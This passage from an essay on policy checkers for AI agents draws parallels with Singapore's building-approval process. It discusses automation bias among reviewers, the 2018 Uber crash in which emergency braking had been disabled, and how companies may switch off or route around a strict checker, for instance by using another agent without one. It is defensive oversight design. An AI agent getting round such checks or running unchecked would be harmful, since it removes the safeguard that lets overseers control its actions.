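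Before the change takes effect, the team can replay last month's traces under both versions and read only the calls whose verdicts differ. If a supposedly editorial amendment changes 300 verdicts, either it wasn't editorial or somebody encoded it wrongly. The team should also keep the old version so that it can explain old verdicts and revert if the new rule causes trouble.

### Trusting a pass, and switching the checker off

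People often check less carefully when software is checking too. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they sometimes followed its wrong advice even though other instruments contradicted it.

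The task was artificial, but plan reviewers and people who approve an agent's actions are in a similar position. A formal sign-off doesn't prevent oversights either, as the lawyers in the Catala experiment showed.

The wording of a pass makes some difference. The hand-written checks for the hospital agent covered 23 of the 57 rules in scope. A green tick would suggest that the agent had complied with the policy, while "23 rules checked, 34 not checked" shows the reviewer that work remains, especially if the screen lists the 34. If the company plants violations among the passed cases and the reviewers find almost none of them, their approval shouldn't be counted as a second safeguard.

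Conversely, people may turn off a checker that interferes too often. In 2018 an Uber test car driving under computer control killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that emergency braking was needed. But Uber had disabled such braking while the computer was driving, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. It relied on the human operator to intervene, although the system was not designed to alert her.

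One accident can't show how often companies do this, but companies that run agents will feel the same pressure. The bluntest policy that FORGE's developers tried more than halved the number of ordinary tasks completed, and a sales team with a target to meet would not tolerate that for long.

People should therefore be able to switch off one faulty rule without switching off the whole checker. They should need the policy owner's agreement to do so, and the rule should come back on automatically after a few days unless the owner renews the decision. In the meantime, the rule can keep running in advisory mode so that the company knows what it is letting through. If the rule guards against serious harm, the company should pause the actions the rule covers or send them to a person.

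Fixing false alarms quickly is the best way to keep people from permanently shutting off the checker. People have a reason to report a false alarm when a fix usually takes a day, but if it takes three months they will work around the checker, perhaps by doing the task with another agent that doesn't have one.

### Authority, liability and weeks of review

Singapore's arrangements depend on a public authority that doesn't design the buildings it approves. The authority can require a standard format from every software vendor and designer, and it can exempt small firms when the costs look too high. A company that runs an agent is both the applicant and the authority. The company can set rules for its own tools but can't make an outside booking service add a field its checker needs. It also loses money whenever its checker is strict. An outside auditor or regulator could correct for this, but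 only with access to the agent's traces and the power to demand changes.

Professional liability has no close equivalent for AI agents either. In *Standard Certification for QP*, a Singapore form for structural work, a named "Qualified Person" certifies that they prepared the plans and calculations and that these comply with the Building Control Act and other applicable law. One person can know a building well enough to do this, but nobody can certify 10,000 tool calls a day. A named manager could instead certify each version of the checker, with its test results and a list of the rules it doesn't cover. The manager would then be answerable for the system, though not for any particular action, and the certification would mean little if signing carelessly had no consequences.

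Building review also has time for discussion. CORENET X's *Refinements to the New Process* allows 20 working days for a gateway, or 30 if a design panel has to meet again. In that time an official can ask the architect what a room is for, consult another agency or reconsider an unusual design. An agent's checker has to return a result within seconds for the agent to be useful, so most of this discussion has to happen earlier, when the company writes the policy. A hospital, for example, can take 20 working days to decide which records an agent "reasonably" needs before an operation, but it has to do so before the agent goes into service.
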